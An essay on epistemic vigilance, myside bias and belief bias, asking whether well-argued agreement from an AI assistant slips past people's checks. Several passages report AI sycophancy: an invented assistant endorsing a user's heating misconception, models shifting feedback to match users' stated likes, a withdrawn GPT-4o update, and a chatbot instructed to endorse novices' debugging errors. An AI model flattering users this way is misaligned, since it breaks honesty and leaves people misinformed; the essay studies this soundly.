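# Can well-argued agreement from an AI get past human epistemic vigilance?

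## What is epistemic vigilance, and what would count as getting past it?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes by which people assess communicated information before accepting it. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) draw on philosophy, linguistics and psychology to explain why people need it. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but others sometimes gain by misleading them. The paper argues that communication could hardly have stayed worthwhile for listeners without some way of filtering it. Those filters developed among human speakers. AI chat assistants are a new kind of speaker that produces fluent reasons on almost any subject within seconds and tends to side with the person asking.

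Suppose a man tells an assistant that he leaves his gas heating on all day while he is at work, because he thinks reheating a cold house would burn more gas than keeping it warm. The assistant replies that this makes good sense, because walls and furniture store a lot of heat, and once they have cooled the boiler has to run flat out for an hour or more to warm them up again. Both of those statements about heating are true, but leaving the heating on still burns more gas in an ordinary house. A house loses heat faster the warmer it is compared with the air outside, so a house kept warm all day loses more heat in total, and the boiler has to replace it. The man probably knows this principle from hot coffee, which cools faster than lukewarm coffee, but nothing in the exchange reminds him of it.

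The user comes away more confident but no better informed. It is harder to say whether he failed to check the answer or checked it and found nothing wrong.

### Trusting enough to understand

Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners must extend some trust before they can work out what a speaker means. In their example, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party, Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers that Joan has money. Andy had thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic. He could take Barbara to mean that Joan has some money, but he already believes that, so Barbara would have had no reason to say it. He therefore looks for a meaning that would be worth telling him if it were true, and concludes that Barbara means Joan can easily afford champagne. Sperber and colleagues call this a tentative stance of trust. Andy has interpreted the remark as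 if he were going to accept it, but he hasn't accepted it yet. The remark also triggers his vigilance, and he will accept it only if he finds no reason to doubt it.

Vigilance in this sense is compatible with a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without fear of collision because everyone monitors where the others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pays closer attention when somebody lurches.

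Source vigilance is the part of epistemic vigilance that involves judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning. That judgment can change with the topic and the occasion. Joan, for example, may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Keeping track of this takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. An AI assistant has no face and lacks most of the other cues people normally use to judge a source.

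Content vigilance means checking whether the message itself is believable. A sound logical proof is believable even from a known liar, and nobody should believe the words "I am mute" when someone speaks them aloud. But a listener can judge most messages only by comparing them with his other beliefs.

### Coherence checking

Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they believe. Sperber and colleagues propose coherence checking as an easier substitute, in which the listener looks for conflicts between a message and the background beliefs that understanding it has already brought to mind.

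Sperber and colleagues give an example in which you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you that he is only 22. Understanding her brings to mind what you know about Gil and about doctors, including your firm belief that becoming a doctor takes many years of study. Being 22 does not logically contradict being a doctor, but given that belief, the two can hardly both be true. You now have to become less confident either that Lucy has his age right or that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues leave open which belief you would revise, but they expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence. When neither change is clearly easier, people usually have to decide consciously, which means thinking about their own beliefs and how well founded each one is.

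The check in this account uses only beliefs that comprehension has activated. If you hadn't thought of what you know about medical training, you would have noticed no problem with Lucy's remark, however well you knew the facts. Similarly, the man with the heating knows enough about hot coffee to refute the assistant's answer, but talk of boilers and cold walls doesn't bring that knowledge to mind.

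Any fuller assessment also starts with this conflict. If you had never thought Gil was a doctor, his age would have been unremarkable, and you would have had no reason to ask how Lucy knew it. When a user has just stated a view and reads a reply supporting it, that view is among their most active beliefs, and the reply fits it perfectly. The fit is little evidence that the view is correct, yet it removes the conflict that would have prompted a closer look. This conclusion follows fairly directly from Sperber and colleagues' account, though they do not draw it themselves.

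Sperber and colleagues remark that a listener's reliance on coherence can help a communicator "to get past his defences". In another of their examples, Andy doubts that his friend Steve has a girlfriend. Barbara thinks Steve has one, but expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. Instead, she tells him that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy has noticed the visits himself, or will take her word for them, and they make the conclusion look much more likely to him. Sperber and colleagues see this as a proper use of argument. Barbara can convince someone who would not have taken her word for the conclusion, and Andy can judge for himself whether the reasons hold up.

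But Barbara is arguing against Andy's opinion, so he has a motive to look for the weak point in her argument. The assistant in the heating case uses the same method on a man who already has no doubts. If he shows the usual myside bias, the tendency to produce and judge evidence and arguments in ways that favour what one already believes, he will not look for reasons to doubt.

### Does the check run by itself?

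Sperber and colleagues call several of their own assumptions rather speculative, and their article surveys other people's experiments without adding new ones. The best direct evidence for an automatic check comes from reaction times. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, showed 32 psychology students short statements one word at a time and asked them whether a given word was spelled correctly. Some statements were obviously true, such as "Perfume contains scents", and others obviously false, such as "Soft soap is edible". Truth was irrelevant to the task, yet the students took 893 milliseconds on average to confirm a correct spelling at the end of a false statement, against 744 at the end of a true one. Reading a false statement apparently triggers a negative response that slows a "yes" answer, even when the question is only about spelling.

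Isberner and Richter's *Can readers ignore implausibility?* found the same interference with events that were merely odd. Their 70 students read that Frank has either a broken pipe or a broken leg, and then that he calls the plumber. Confirming the spelling of "plumber" took them 990 milliseconds after the pipe and 1,103 after the leg. In a second experiment, 67 students judged whether the word had changed colour instead of checking its spelling. The delay shrank to about 30 milliseconds (685 against 654), and the statistical support was weaker. Isberner and Richter suggest that because people can notice a colour change without understanding the sentence, the students may have read less deeply and so checked less. If they are right, a user who skims a long answer is less protected than one who reads it.

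The effect also occurs with opinions, which are closer to what people discuss with chatbots. Gilead, Sela and Maril (2019), in *That's My Truth*, asked people to judge whether opinion statements were grammatical, and later asked whether they agreed with them. People confirmed correct grammar faster when they shared the opinion. Jarrett (2018), in *Our brains rapidly and automatically process opinions we agree with*, describes a follow-up designed to rule out the possibility that familiar opinions are simply easier to read. Participants had to say whether a statement such as "coriander is tasty" expressed something positive or, in other trials, something negative. They answered "yes" to either question faster when they agreed with the statement. So the automatic response seems to favour agreement itself, at least in the first second or so.

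These experiments used very short texts and measured reactions lasting a fraction of a second. They show that readers register a misfit without trying to, but they don't show what readers do next. A single sentence about soap is also very different from four paragraphs of reasoned support for something the reader has just said. Wertgen (2022), in *The Role of Source Credibility in the Validation of Text Information*, found that a source's credibility can alter even this routine comparison.

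An older line of research holds that people accept whatever they understand and reject the false parts afterwards. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) took this idea from Spinoza in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*. In their best-known experiment, participants learned supposed Hopi words from sentences like "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE. Distracting them when the label appeared made them more likely to remember false sentences as true.

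Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. Richter and colleagues tested a related explanation by repeating the procedure with real facts. When the students knew little about the subject, such as whether toothpaste contains sulphur, distraction cut their later accuracy on false statements from 55 to 45 per cent. When they held firm beliefs, accuracy fell from 83 to 79 per cent, which was not statistically significant. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) also reran the Hopi study with real-world statements and found that people leaned towards "true" for plausible statements and "false" for implausible ones.

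The belief-first view still has defenders. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* points out that people use information they took in while distracted as a premise for further inferences, which suggests that they believe it. Richter and colleagues say that their results limit Gilbert's model without refuting it. The dispute matters less than one might expect for the question of agreeing assistants, because the man with the heating ends up believing the answer on either account. On Gilbert's account, he believed it at once and had no reason to go back over it, while on the rival account, his mind compared it with what he was thinking about and found a good match.

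Michaelian (2013) raises a different objection in *The Evolution of Testimony*, arguing that testimony is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, not because listeners are vigilant. The argument draws on research showing that people are bad at detecting deception. Sperber and colleagues partly agree, reporting that even trained observers struggle to spot lies from behaviour and that three-year-olds can lie undetected. This evidence bears mostly on source vigilance, since someone who cannot spot a lie from the speaker's behaviour may still notice that the story is inconsistent. But if Michaelian is broadly right, the outlook is worse for users of an agreeable assistant, because the main safeguard was the speaker's honesty and listeners' own defences are weak.

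### How a false message gets through

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports. It often contains no argument, as when an assistant calls a weak poem wonderful. Well-argued agreement is an AI answer that sides with the user's view and supports it with coherent reasons, whether or not the view is right. Such agreement is often correct. If the man had said that heating an empty house wastes gas, the assistant should have agreed and explained why. The answer he got was both sycophantic and well argued. It relied on one-sided evidence, meaning true or plausible evidence selected because it supports the user's view.

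Such an answer might get through because the reader never starts to check it. The reaction-time experiments suggest that this is rare when he has understood the sentence and knows something about the subject. It is more likely when he is skimming or does not care. Sperber and colleagues give the example of hearing a radio comment about a sport one neither follows nor understands. Few people would bother to decide whether to believe it.

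The check can also run and find nothing. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, imagines a student asking an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. One wrong answer is that every bounce uses up some energy. A student who understands that energy is conserved will immediately notice that the answer doesn't say where the energy went. A student with the common misconception that energy gets consumed won't notice a problem, because the answer fits what he believes. The same misconception would make the correct answer harder for him to accept. The check also found nothing in the heating case, although the man there had the knowledge he needed. He wasn't thinking of it, and the answer gave him no reason to.

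In other cases the check raises a doubt and the reader overrides it. Kubsch's student might also hear that, by the work-energy theorem, gravity does negative work on the rising ball and so dissipates some of its energy. That is wrong, since the ball regains on the way down the kinetic energy it lost to gravity on the way up. The student knows enough to sense that something is wrong, but the terminology is impressive and the tone is confident, so he lets it go. The doubt may even predate the conversation, as when a user who half suspects that he is wrong asks an assistant for its opinion and a well-argued yes puts the suspicion to rest. Kubsch's paper is a theoretical argument, and Kubsch says that vigilance most needs testing when an AI is confidently wrong.

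Telling these apart matters in practice. Advice to read carefully may help someone who was skimming, but it does little for the man with the heating, who needs someone to mention the coffee. He could read the answer three times and find it more convincing each time.

### A test for evasion

Someone who accepts an answer may have done so because it satisfied their vigilance, not because it got past it. People should accept sound answers, including ones that agree with them. Even accepting a false answer proves little. Kubsch points out that a reader who trusts a claim is using his knowledge properly if nothing he knows gives him reason to doubt it, even if the claim turns out to be wrong.

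Kubsch takes a better criterion from signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity from their threshold. Sensitivity is how well the person tells sound messages from unsound ones, and the threshold is how convincing a message of either kind must seem before they accept it. *H* is the share of sound messages the person accepts, *F* is the share of unsound ones they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity is then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the threshold is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. A lower *c* means the person accepts messages more readily.

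An agreeing AI gets past vigilance if it makes the user worse at telling sound messages from unsound ones, or if it lowers their threshold for accepting messages without giving them grounds to think the messages are more reliable. When the user has such grounds, a lower threshold can be sensible, because calibrated vigilance means checking messages in proportion to how likely they are to be wrong. For example, someone who has found a source dependable over many months may reasonably check it less. The invented figures below show how these cases differ.

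| Answers the user reads | Share that are sound | Accepts of the sound | Accepts of the unsound | *d′* | *c* | Accepts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers | 50% | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 55% |
| Agreeing answers, sensitivity falls | 50% | 66% | 46% | 0.51 | −0.16 | 56% |
| Agreeing answers, threshold falls | 50% | 91% | 49% | 1.37 | −0.66 | 70% |
| Agreeing answers, user is usually right | 90% | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |

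Overall acceptance is a poor measure of vigilance. It rises most in the last row, where the user's vigilance has not changed and he is only reading more answers that deserve acceptance. It hardly changes in the second row, even though he has lost most of his ability to tell good answers from bad.

The test therefore always compares how well a person separates sound from unsound claims when the answers take his side with how well he would have done if they had not. Researchers need to include both right and wrong claims and record the responses to each kind separately. That is straightforward for questions about heating bills and bouncing balls. Contested political questions have no agreed answers to check against, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as people growing more certain without learning anything that justifies it.

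## Do people check arguments for their own side less carefully?

People usually check an argument less carefully when they already accept its conclusion. Psychologists established this by studying arguments made by people, mostly before chatbots existed. They still disagree about why it happens and how much harm it does.

One influential explanation is the argumentative theory of reasoning. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. Reasons let a speaker convince someone who would not simply take their word, as in the example of Barbara and Andy.

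If that is right, it makes sense for people to be less demanding about the arguments they produce than about the ones they receive. A speaker wants support for a position they already hold. Starting with a weak argument does them little harm, because a listener who finds it unconvincing will object and the speaker can then improve it. But a listener who accepts a weak argument may be misled.

Mercier and Sperber use this to explain why people do so badly alone on problems they can solve together. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and must choose which ones to turn over to test a rule about them. About 10 per cent get it right alone, while groups have reached 80 per cent. Transcripts show that most group members gave up their first answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong. People also seem more willing to look for evidence against a hypothesis when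 they think someone else came up with it.

The improvement depends on somebody objecting. Mercier and Sperber write that when everyone in a group already agrees, each member finds arguments for the shared view, nobody examines them critically, and the members end up with more reasons to hold it. They consider such discussions rather artificial, because people who agree seldom debate unless an institution makes them. But people voluntarily do something fairly similar when they ask a chatbot what it thinks of their opinion.

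Evans (2011) replies in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people came to use it for reflective thinking and important decisions. Psychologists don't need to settle how reasoning evolved to test whether people check arguments for their own side less carefully.

### A trick with people's own arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) had people judge their own arguments without realising they had written them. Simply comparing the arguments people write with the ones they read would prove little, because the arguments themselves differ.

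In their first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online. Each problem left one premise unstated and offered five possible answers, and participants had to explain their choice. In an invented problem of the same type, a bookshop stocks atlases, none of the atlases is second-hand, and the participant must choose what follows for certain about the shop's books. The unstated premise is that atlases are books, so the correct answer is that some of the shop's books are not second-hand. A tempting wrong answer is that none of the shop's books is second-hand.

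The participants then went through the problems again. For each one, the screen reminded them of their own answer and showed a different answer with an explanation, supposedly from another participant. They could then change their answer. On the fourth problem the reminder was false. Participants who had answered wrongly read that they had given the valid answer, and those who had answered correctly read that they had given the most common wrong one. Their real answer, with the explanation they had written for it, appeared as the other participant's.

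Afterwards, Trouche and colleagues described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Fifty-three per cent said they had, but only about a third of those could pick out the right problem. The main analysis covers 108 people who had not noticed. Of these, 56 per cent rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66 per cent of their own arguments for wrong answers but 41 per cent of those for right answers. The share of this group with a right answer rose from 41 to 62 per cent.

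The earlier experiment could not show how critical people had been while writing their arguments. A follow-up with 174 participants began by asking for a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. Participants then wrote an argument for that answer and could change it. Only 23 did, while 141 kept theirs, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13 per cent) as a wrong one (17 per cent). The experiment then repeated the trick, which 46 per cent said they noticed. The 86 people in the main analysis rejected 69 per cent of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43 per cent of those for right ones.

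These figures give a rough estimate of sensitivity, the *d′* of the previous section. While justifying their own answers, the people who later missed the trick kept 76 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so their sensitivity was about zero. When they judged the resulting arguments thinking they were somebody else's, it was about 0.7. Practice does not explain the difference, because participants' average score stayed at 2.9 out of five when they saw the problems a second time and wrote their arguments.

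Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises a reasonable doubt about whether the people left in the analysis were paying much attention, since those who had solved the problems correctly were more likely to notice the trick. Inattention alone would not lead people to reject bad arguments more often than good ones. But everyone with a bad argument also had the right answer on the screen, labelled as their own, and some may have recognised it as right without examining the argument.

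### Whose argument is it when an assistant agrees?

An assistant that restates a user's view is another speaker, but it says what the user would have said. We can't tell from Trouche and colleagues' trick whether people would check such an argument as they check their own or as they check other people's, because the trick changed two things at once. It made participants think that the argument was someone else's and that they had given a different answer. No participant judged their own argument while thinking that it was someone else's but that they agreed with it, which would be much closer to reading an agreeable reply.

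If people are strict with an argument because it comes from someone else, they should catch an assistant's weak arguments even when it takes their side. If they are strict because they disagree with the argument, they will treat the arguments of an assistant that takes their side much like their own.

Trouche and colleagues favour disagreement as the explanation. They write that people tend to evaluate any argument superficially, including other people's, when they agree with its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe another experiment, in which participants read equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect their evaluation. Mercier and Sperber still expect a speaker's standing to influence how much effort people put into understanding the reasons.

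Neither the trick nor the trust experiment varied agreement on its own. Older experiments come closer, because every argument comes from someone else and only the reader's opinion of the conclusion differs.

### Extra scrutiny for unwelcome arguments

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, gave 54 students 14 one-line arguments, one for each side of seven issues. The students had stated their own views on these issues weeks earlier. For example, the argument for abolishing the death penalty was that innocent people might be sentenced to death, and the argument for keeping it was that an executed person will never commit another crime. The students rated how well each conclusion followed from its premise, and the instructions stressed that this was different from whether they agreed with the conclusion.

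On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated arguments against their position about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent longer reading the opposing arguments. There was no reliable difference on the other two issues, death sentences for minors and blood alcohol checks.

In Edwards and Smith's explanation, readers first compare an argument with their existing beliefs, much as in coherence checking. If they find a conflict, they deliberately search memory for material that would undermine the argument, which takes time. In Edwards and Smith's second experiment, students who listed their thoughts about an argument came up with about four objections on average when they opposed its conclusion, and about one when they favoured it.

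The extra scrutiny doesn't necessarily lead to better judgment. Students with strong feelings about an issue raised more objections to the other side, but they also repeated themselves more. People looking for objections to a good argument can easily come up with bad ones. The experiments also had no agreed measure of how strong each argument was, so they show a double standard but not which side's arguments the students judged more accurately.

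*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found that participants disputed arguments against their views on affirmative action and gun control, and uncritically accepted arguments that supported their views.

### Two sides reading the same evidence

The best-known experiment in this area used research findings instead of one-line arguments. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, selected 48 Stanford students, half firmly in favour of the death penalty and half firmly against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, they first saw a brief statement of the results, then the methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies.

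On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study on their side at 1.5 and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated even the study on their side slightly below zero, at −0.3, but they rated the other study lower, at −2.1. Lord and colleagues called this pattern biased assimilation.

The unwelcome study did have some influence at first. After seeing only its results, supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 0.7 points against it. After reading the details and criticisms, they said the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour, apparently because the extra detail gave them something to object to. After reading both studies, supporters reported a total shift of 1.5 points in favour, and opponents reported a shift of 1.7 points against.

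Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found biased assimilation at least as strong as in the original. Supporters rated the quality of the study that favored their side 3.2 points above the other, compared with 3.1 in the original, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points above, compared with 1.8.

The evidence that people moved further apart is much weaker. Lord and colleagues' students estimated how much their own opinions had changed, and Guess and Coppock report that no replication has found polarization when opinions were measured before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies and found substantial biased assimilation, as well as polarization in the changes people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on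 Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

The 1979 experiment also had no control group, since everyone read the same mix of studies. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly varied how many studies on each side people read. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, 686 people took part, and each study against the death penalty moved supporters about a third of a point toward opposing it on a seven-point scale. People can evidently rate a study as poor and still shift their views toward its conclusion.

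Each study in favour of the death penalty moved the same supporters by only 0.015 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero. So evidence that people check less carefully does not necessarily change their opinions much, perhaps because people who already hold a view have little room to move further towards it. Guess and Coppock also found no sign of backlash in two larger experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, though they point out that averages cannot rule out backlash in some individuals.

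### Believable conclusions

Logic problems have right answers, so researchers can use them to test whether agreeing with a conclusion makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad. Consider the syllogism "All mammals breathe air, and all whales breathe air, so all whales are mammals." The premises and the conclusion are all true, but the conclusion does not follow, because the premises leave open whether any whales are mammals. The same argument about lizards also has true premises, but its conclusion, that all lizards are mammals, is false.

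Most people will spot the fault more easily in the lizard version. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is rather than how well the premises support it. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people to judge whether arguments of both kinds were valid. The table gives the share they accepted, with *d′* and the threshold *c* calculated from those shares.

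| Conclusion | Accepted when valid | Accepted when invalid | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% | 0.67 | −0.89 |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% | 1.43 | 0.57 |

People accepted far more arguments with believable conclusions, and they seem to have been worse at telling valid ones from invalid ones. Mercier and Sperber (2011) report that people spend as long on believable conclusions as on unbelievable ones. Their explanation is that people try to confirm conclusions they believe and disprove ones they don't, and they discover that an argument is invalid by trying to disprove its conclusion.

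Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs*, argue that belief changes only the threshold. The formula for *d′* assumes that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in how convincing they seem. If the valid ones vary more, a person could produce both rows of the table with no change in ability, just by becoming readier to say "valid".

Either change would count as getting past vigilance under the test in the previous section, because a believable conclusion is not evidence that the argument for it is valid. The remedies might differ, since someone whose threshold has dropped may only need a reason to be stricter, while someone who can no longer tell valid arguments from invalid ones needs help finding the flaw.

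### Intelligence and knowledge

Stanovich, West and Toplak found that myside bias is only weakly related to intelligence. Mercier and Sperber (2011), drawing on work by Stanovich and West, write that everybody seems to show the bias to some degree, whatever their general intelligence or open-mindedness. They add that courses in critical thinking do not seem to have helped much.

Knowledge can make the imbalance worse. According to Mercier and Sperber, Taber and Lodge observed attitude polarization most easily in their most knowledgeable participants, who could think of more counterarguments. People may never use that knowledge to test an argument they welcome.

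### When unequal checking is reasonable

Checking unwelcome claims more carefully can be sensible. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, and Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to Be Biased*, defend the practice on the grounds that a claim is more likely to be wrong if it conflicts with well-founded beliefs.

Suppose a doctor is 90 per cent sure, on good grounds, that a treatment works. She also knows that four in five studies in the field are sound and always reach the right conclusion, while the rest are worthless and equally likely to reach either conclusion. She reads a new study and knows only its result.

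| Result of the new study | Chance that the study is sound | Chance that the treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment works | 88% | 99% |
| The treatment does not work | 44% | 50% |

The doctor should think less of the unwelcome study even though she has found nothing wrong with it, so the quality ratings in Lord and colleagues' study do not by themselves prove that the students were unreasonable. But she should also become much less confident in the treatment, much as the supporters in Guess and Coppock's study moved towards evidence they disliked. If she has an hour for checking, she should spend it on the unwelcome study, because that study has left her quite unsure whether the treatment works. After a welcome study, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that she was wrong.

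This defence works only if there are good reasons for the starting belief. If the doctor's 90 per cent came from an advertisement, she would have no good reason to doubt the unwelcome study more than the welcome one. The man with the gas heating is in the same position, because his belief about reheating a cold house is a guess, which gives him little reason to accept arguments that agree with it without checking them.

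Mixed evidence should not make the doctor more certain, either. One study on each side would leave her at 90 per cent, because the two results cancel out. Someone who becomes surer after reading both may have used their belief to dismiss one study and then counted the other at full value. But Guess and Coppock note that polarization can be consistent with Bayesian updating when people disagree about how likely each result would be if the claim were true.

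The defence also doesn't apply when people are judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, as Edwards and Smith asked their students to do. The syllogism about whales is invalid no matter how sure someone is that whales are mammals.

The example also assumes that worthless studies are as likely to contradict the doctor as to support her, and this assumption doesn't hold for flatterers. A junior colleague who endorses everything the doctor proposes will also endorse her mistakes, and the doctor will miss them if she only checks arguments from people who object.

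## Can people tell when an AI agrees only to please them?

The doctor can protect herself from the colleague who endorses everything once she learns that he does. If she hears him praise a plan on Monday and the opposite plan on Friday, she can stop counting his approval as support. Noticing this requires source vigilance, and people have much more evidence for judging a colleague than a chatbot.

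### What is left to judge

Listeners can consider what a human speaker stands to gain, how often he has been right before, and what he would lose by being wrong. A heating engineer who recommends a new boiler has an interest in selling one, but bad advice could damage his reputation in the town because his customers talk to each other. If he is only repeating something he heard, they can ask where he heard it.

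Kubsch argues that almost none of this is available with a chatbot. Its answers draw on more sources than it can name, nobody stakes a reputation on any claim, and a plain chat gives the user nothing to follow up. Some systems add citations, but an invented reference looks just like a real one. Kubsch mentions a check of research proposals that a leading model had drafted without grounding them in the literature, which found that 44.5 per cent of the references were made up.

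This is slightly overstated, because the companies behind chatbots do have reputations and interests. A company that sells subscriptions wants satisfied customers. A user who kept that in mind could treat an assistant's agreement as the advice to check first, as he would the engineer's recommendation of a new boiler. But he would have to know that the assistant tends to agree with users, and remember it just when it tells him what he wants to hear.

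Kubsch expects most users to fill the gap by imagining a speaker, based on the tone of the answer and what they already believe about experts. Someone who thinks of science as technical and settled will imagine an authority, while someone whose community has been harmed by scientists may imagine a speaker they distrust and reject a correct answer just as quickly. Either way, they judge the answer by its imagined speaker and don't examine the claim itself.

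Some evidence suggests that people credit chatbots with qualities they miss in other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students picked an AI 28 per cent of the time, second only to an adult at 35 per cent, and those with less trust in people tended to pick it more often. The researchers suggest that such students see AI as more neutral or competent. Their study is small and exploratory, but if they are right, some users go to a chatbot because they think it won't take sides.

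### Training on approval

Developers train chat assistants partly on people's opinions of their answers. In the standard method, people choose the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score well with that model. If people always chose the more accurate answer, accurate answers would score best. But people who can't tell which answer is more accurate have to choose on some other basis, and one they like is agreement with their own views.

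Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The second model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and an assistant trained hard enough to maximise that score will agree almost every time.

Sharma and colleagues published the best-known early evidence in 2023. As Naveed and Fain (2026) summarise it in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people's recorded preferences can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful, and models sometimes abandon correct answers when a user challenges them.

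Naveed and Fain repeated several of Sharma and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model. In one test, the model gave feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user about the piece. When the user claimed to really like the piece, the feedback became more positive in 95 per cent of the comparisons that showed a difference. The figure was 80 per cent when the user claimed to have written it and 2 per cent when the user claimed to dislike it. An instruction to put accuracy before agreement reduced the first figure to 65 per cent, still well above the 50 per cent expected if the remark had no effect.

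OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check".

### Are people hard to fool?

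Hugo Mercier, who developed the argumentative theory of reasoning with Sperber, argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. His page on the book, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, attributes even belief in quack medicine and wild rumours to bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well.

In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier tells Rob Wiblin that chimpanzees will usually ignore someone who points to show them where something is. People accept vastly more from others, and Mercier argues that they can do this safely because they check what they are told. They doubt claims that are too implausible and judge plausible ones mainly by the source, such as a newspaper they consider reliable or a colleague who knows the field.

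Kubsch accepts this account of how people deal with each other but denies that it applies to chatbots. People who speak confidently and fluently lose reputation over time if their confidence proves misplaced, so these traits are some evidence of whether to believe them. Training on approval produces the same traits in a chatbot because users like them, but without the risk to reputation that made them informative. People's judgment could therefore be as good as Mercier says and still mislead them about chatbots, because it relies on these traits.

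The argument is theoretical, and its weak point is that people can learn which sources to trust. Kubsch cites an experiment by Tenney and colleagues in which people preferred a confident source until an error showed that its confidence was unwarranted. After that, they preferred the source whose confidence matched its accuracy. Kubsch also thinks readers can learn to see hedging as a sign of a careful source and unvarying confidence as a reason for suspicion. If users regularly caught their assistants agreeing with mistakes, they could learn to discount that agreement, as the doctor discounts her colleague's.

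Whether people can tell depends on the mistakes coming to light. The man who heats his empty house will get a gas bill, but the bill also depends on the weather and the price of gas, and he has no bill for the same period with the heating off to compare it with.

Mercier could also reply that an AI's agreement does little harm because people already hold the belief. He points out that a small minority in every society has firmly opposed vaccination since it began, but their stated reasons have changed completely. People once feared that smallpox inoculation would turn them into cows, and more recently that vaccines cause autism. In his view, people feel uneasy first and then take justifications from whatever is around them, so a chatbot that supplied one would not have created the belief. This fits Guess and Coppock's finding that supporters of the death penalty hardly changed their views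 when they read another study in its favour.

But that reply only applies to people who have already made up their minds. Someone who asks a chatbot about a half-formed plan may act on the answer, and someone with a misconception may miss a chance to have it corrected. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* similarly agrees with the book that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubts that their vigilance makes deception rare.

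### Debugging with a chatbot that agrees

Bo and colleagues tested whether novices notice sycophancy when it harms their work. Their 24 participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each had to repair two faulty programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each. Participants first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to make repairs with a chatbot's help. They used a different chatbot for each program, and nobody told them that the two behaved differently.

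Both chatbots ran on the same model and received notes on the participant's misconceptions from another model that had the solutions. One chatbot had instructions to be sycophantic, so it mostly endorsed the misconceptions, while the other had no such instructions and mostly corrected them.

Participants achieved 49 per cent of the possible improvement in their program's predictions with the correcting chatbot and 5 per cent with the sycophantic one. They also rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program before and after the repairs. The correcting chatbot moved their confidence towards the right answers, particularly where they had started wrong, while the sycophantic one produced no reliable change. The researchers coded participants as relying on unhelpful advice in 47 per cent of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3 per cent of those with the correcting one.

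Afterwards, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five described a difference in tone, formatting or depth of explanation. Only seven mentioned anything like sycophancy, for example that one chatbot had just told them their thoughts were right. Bo and colleagues say that 71 per cent detected no differences, but that figure includes the five who did notice one.

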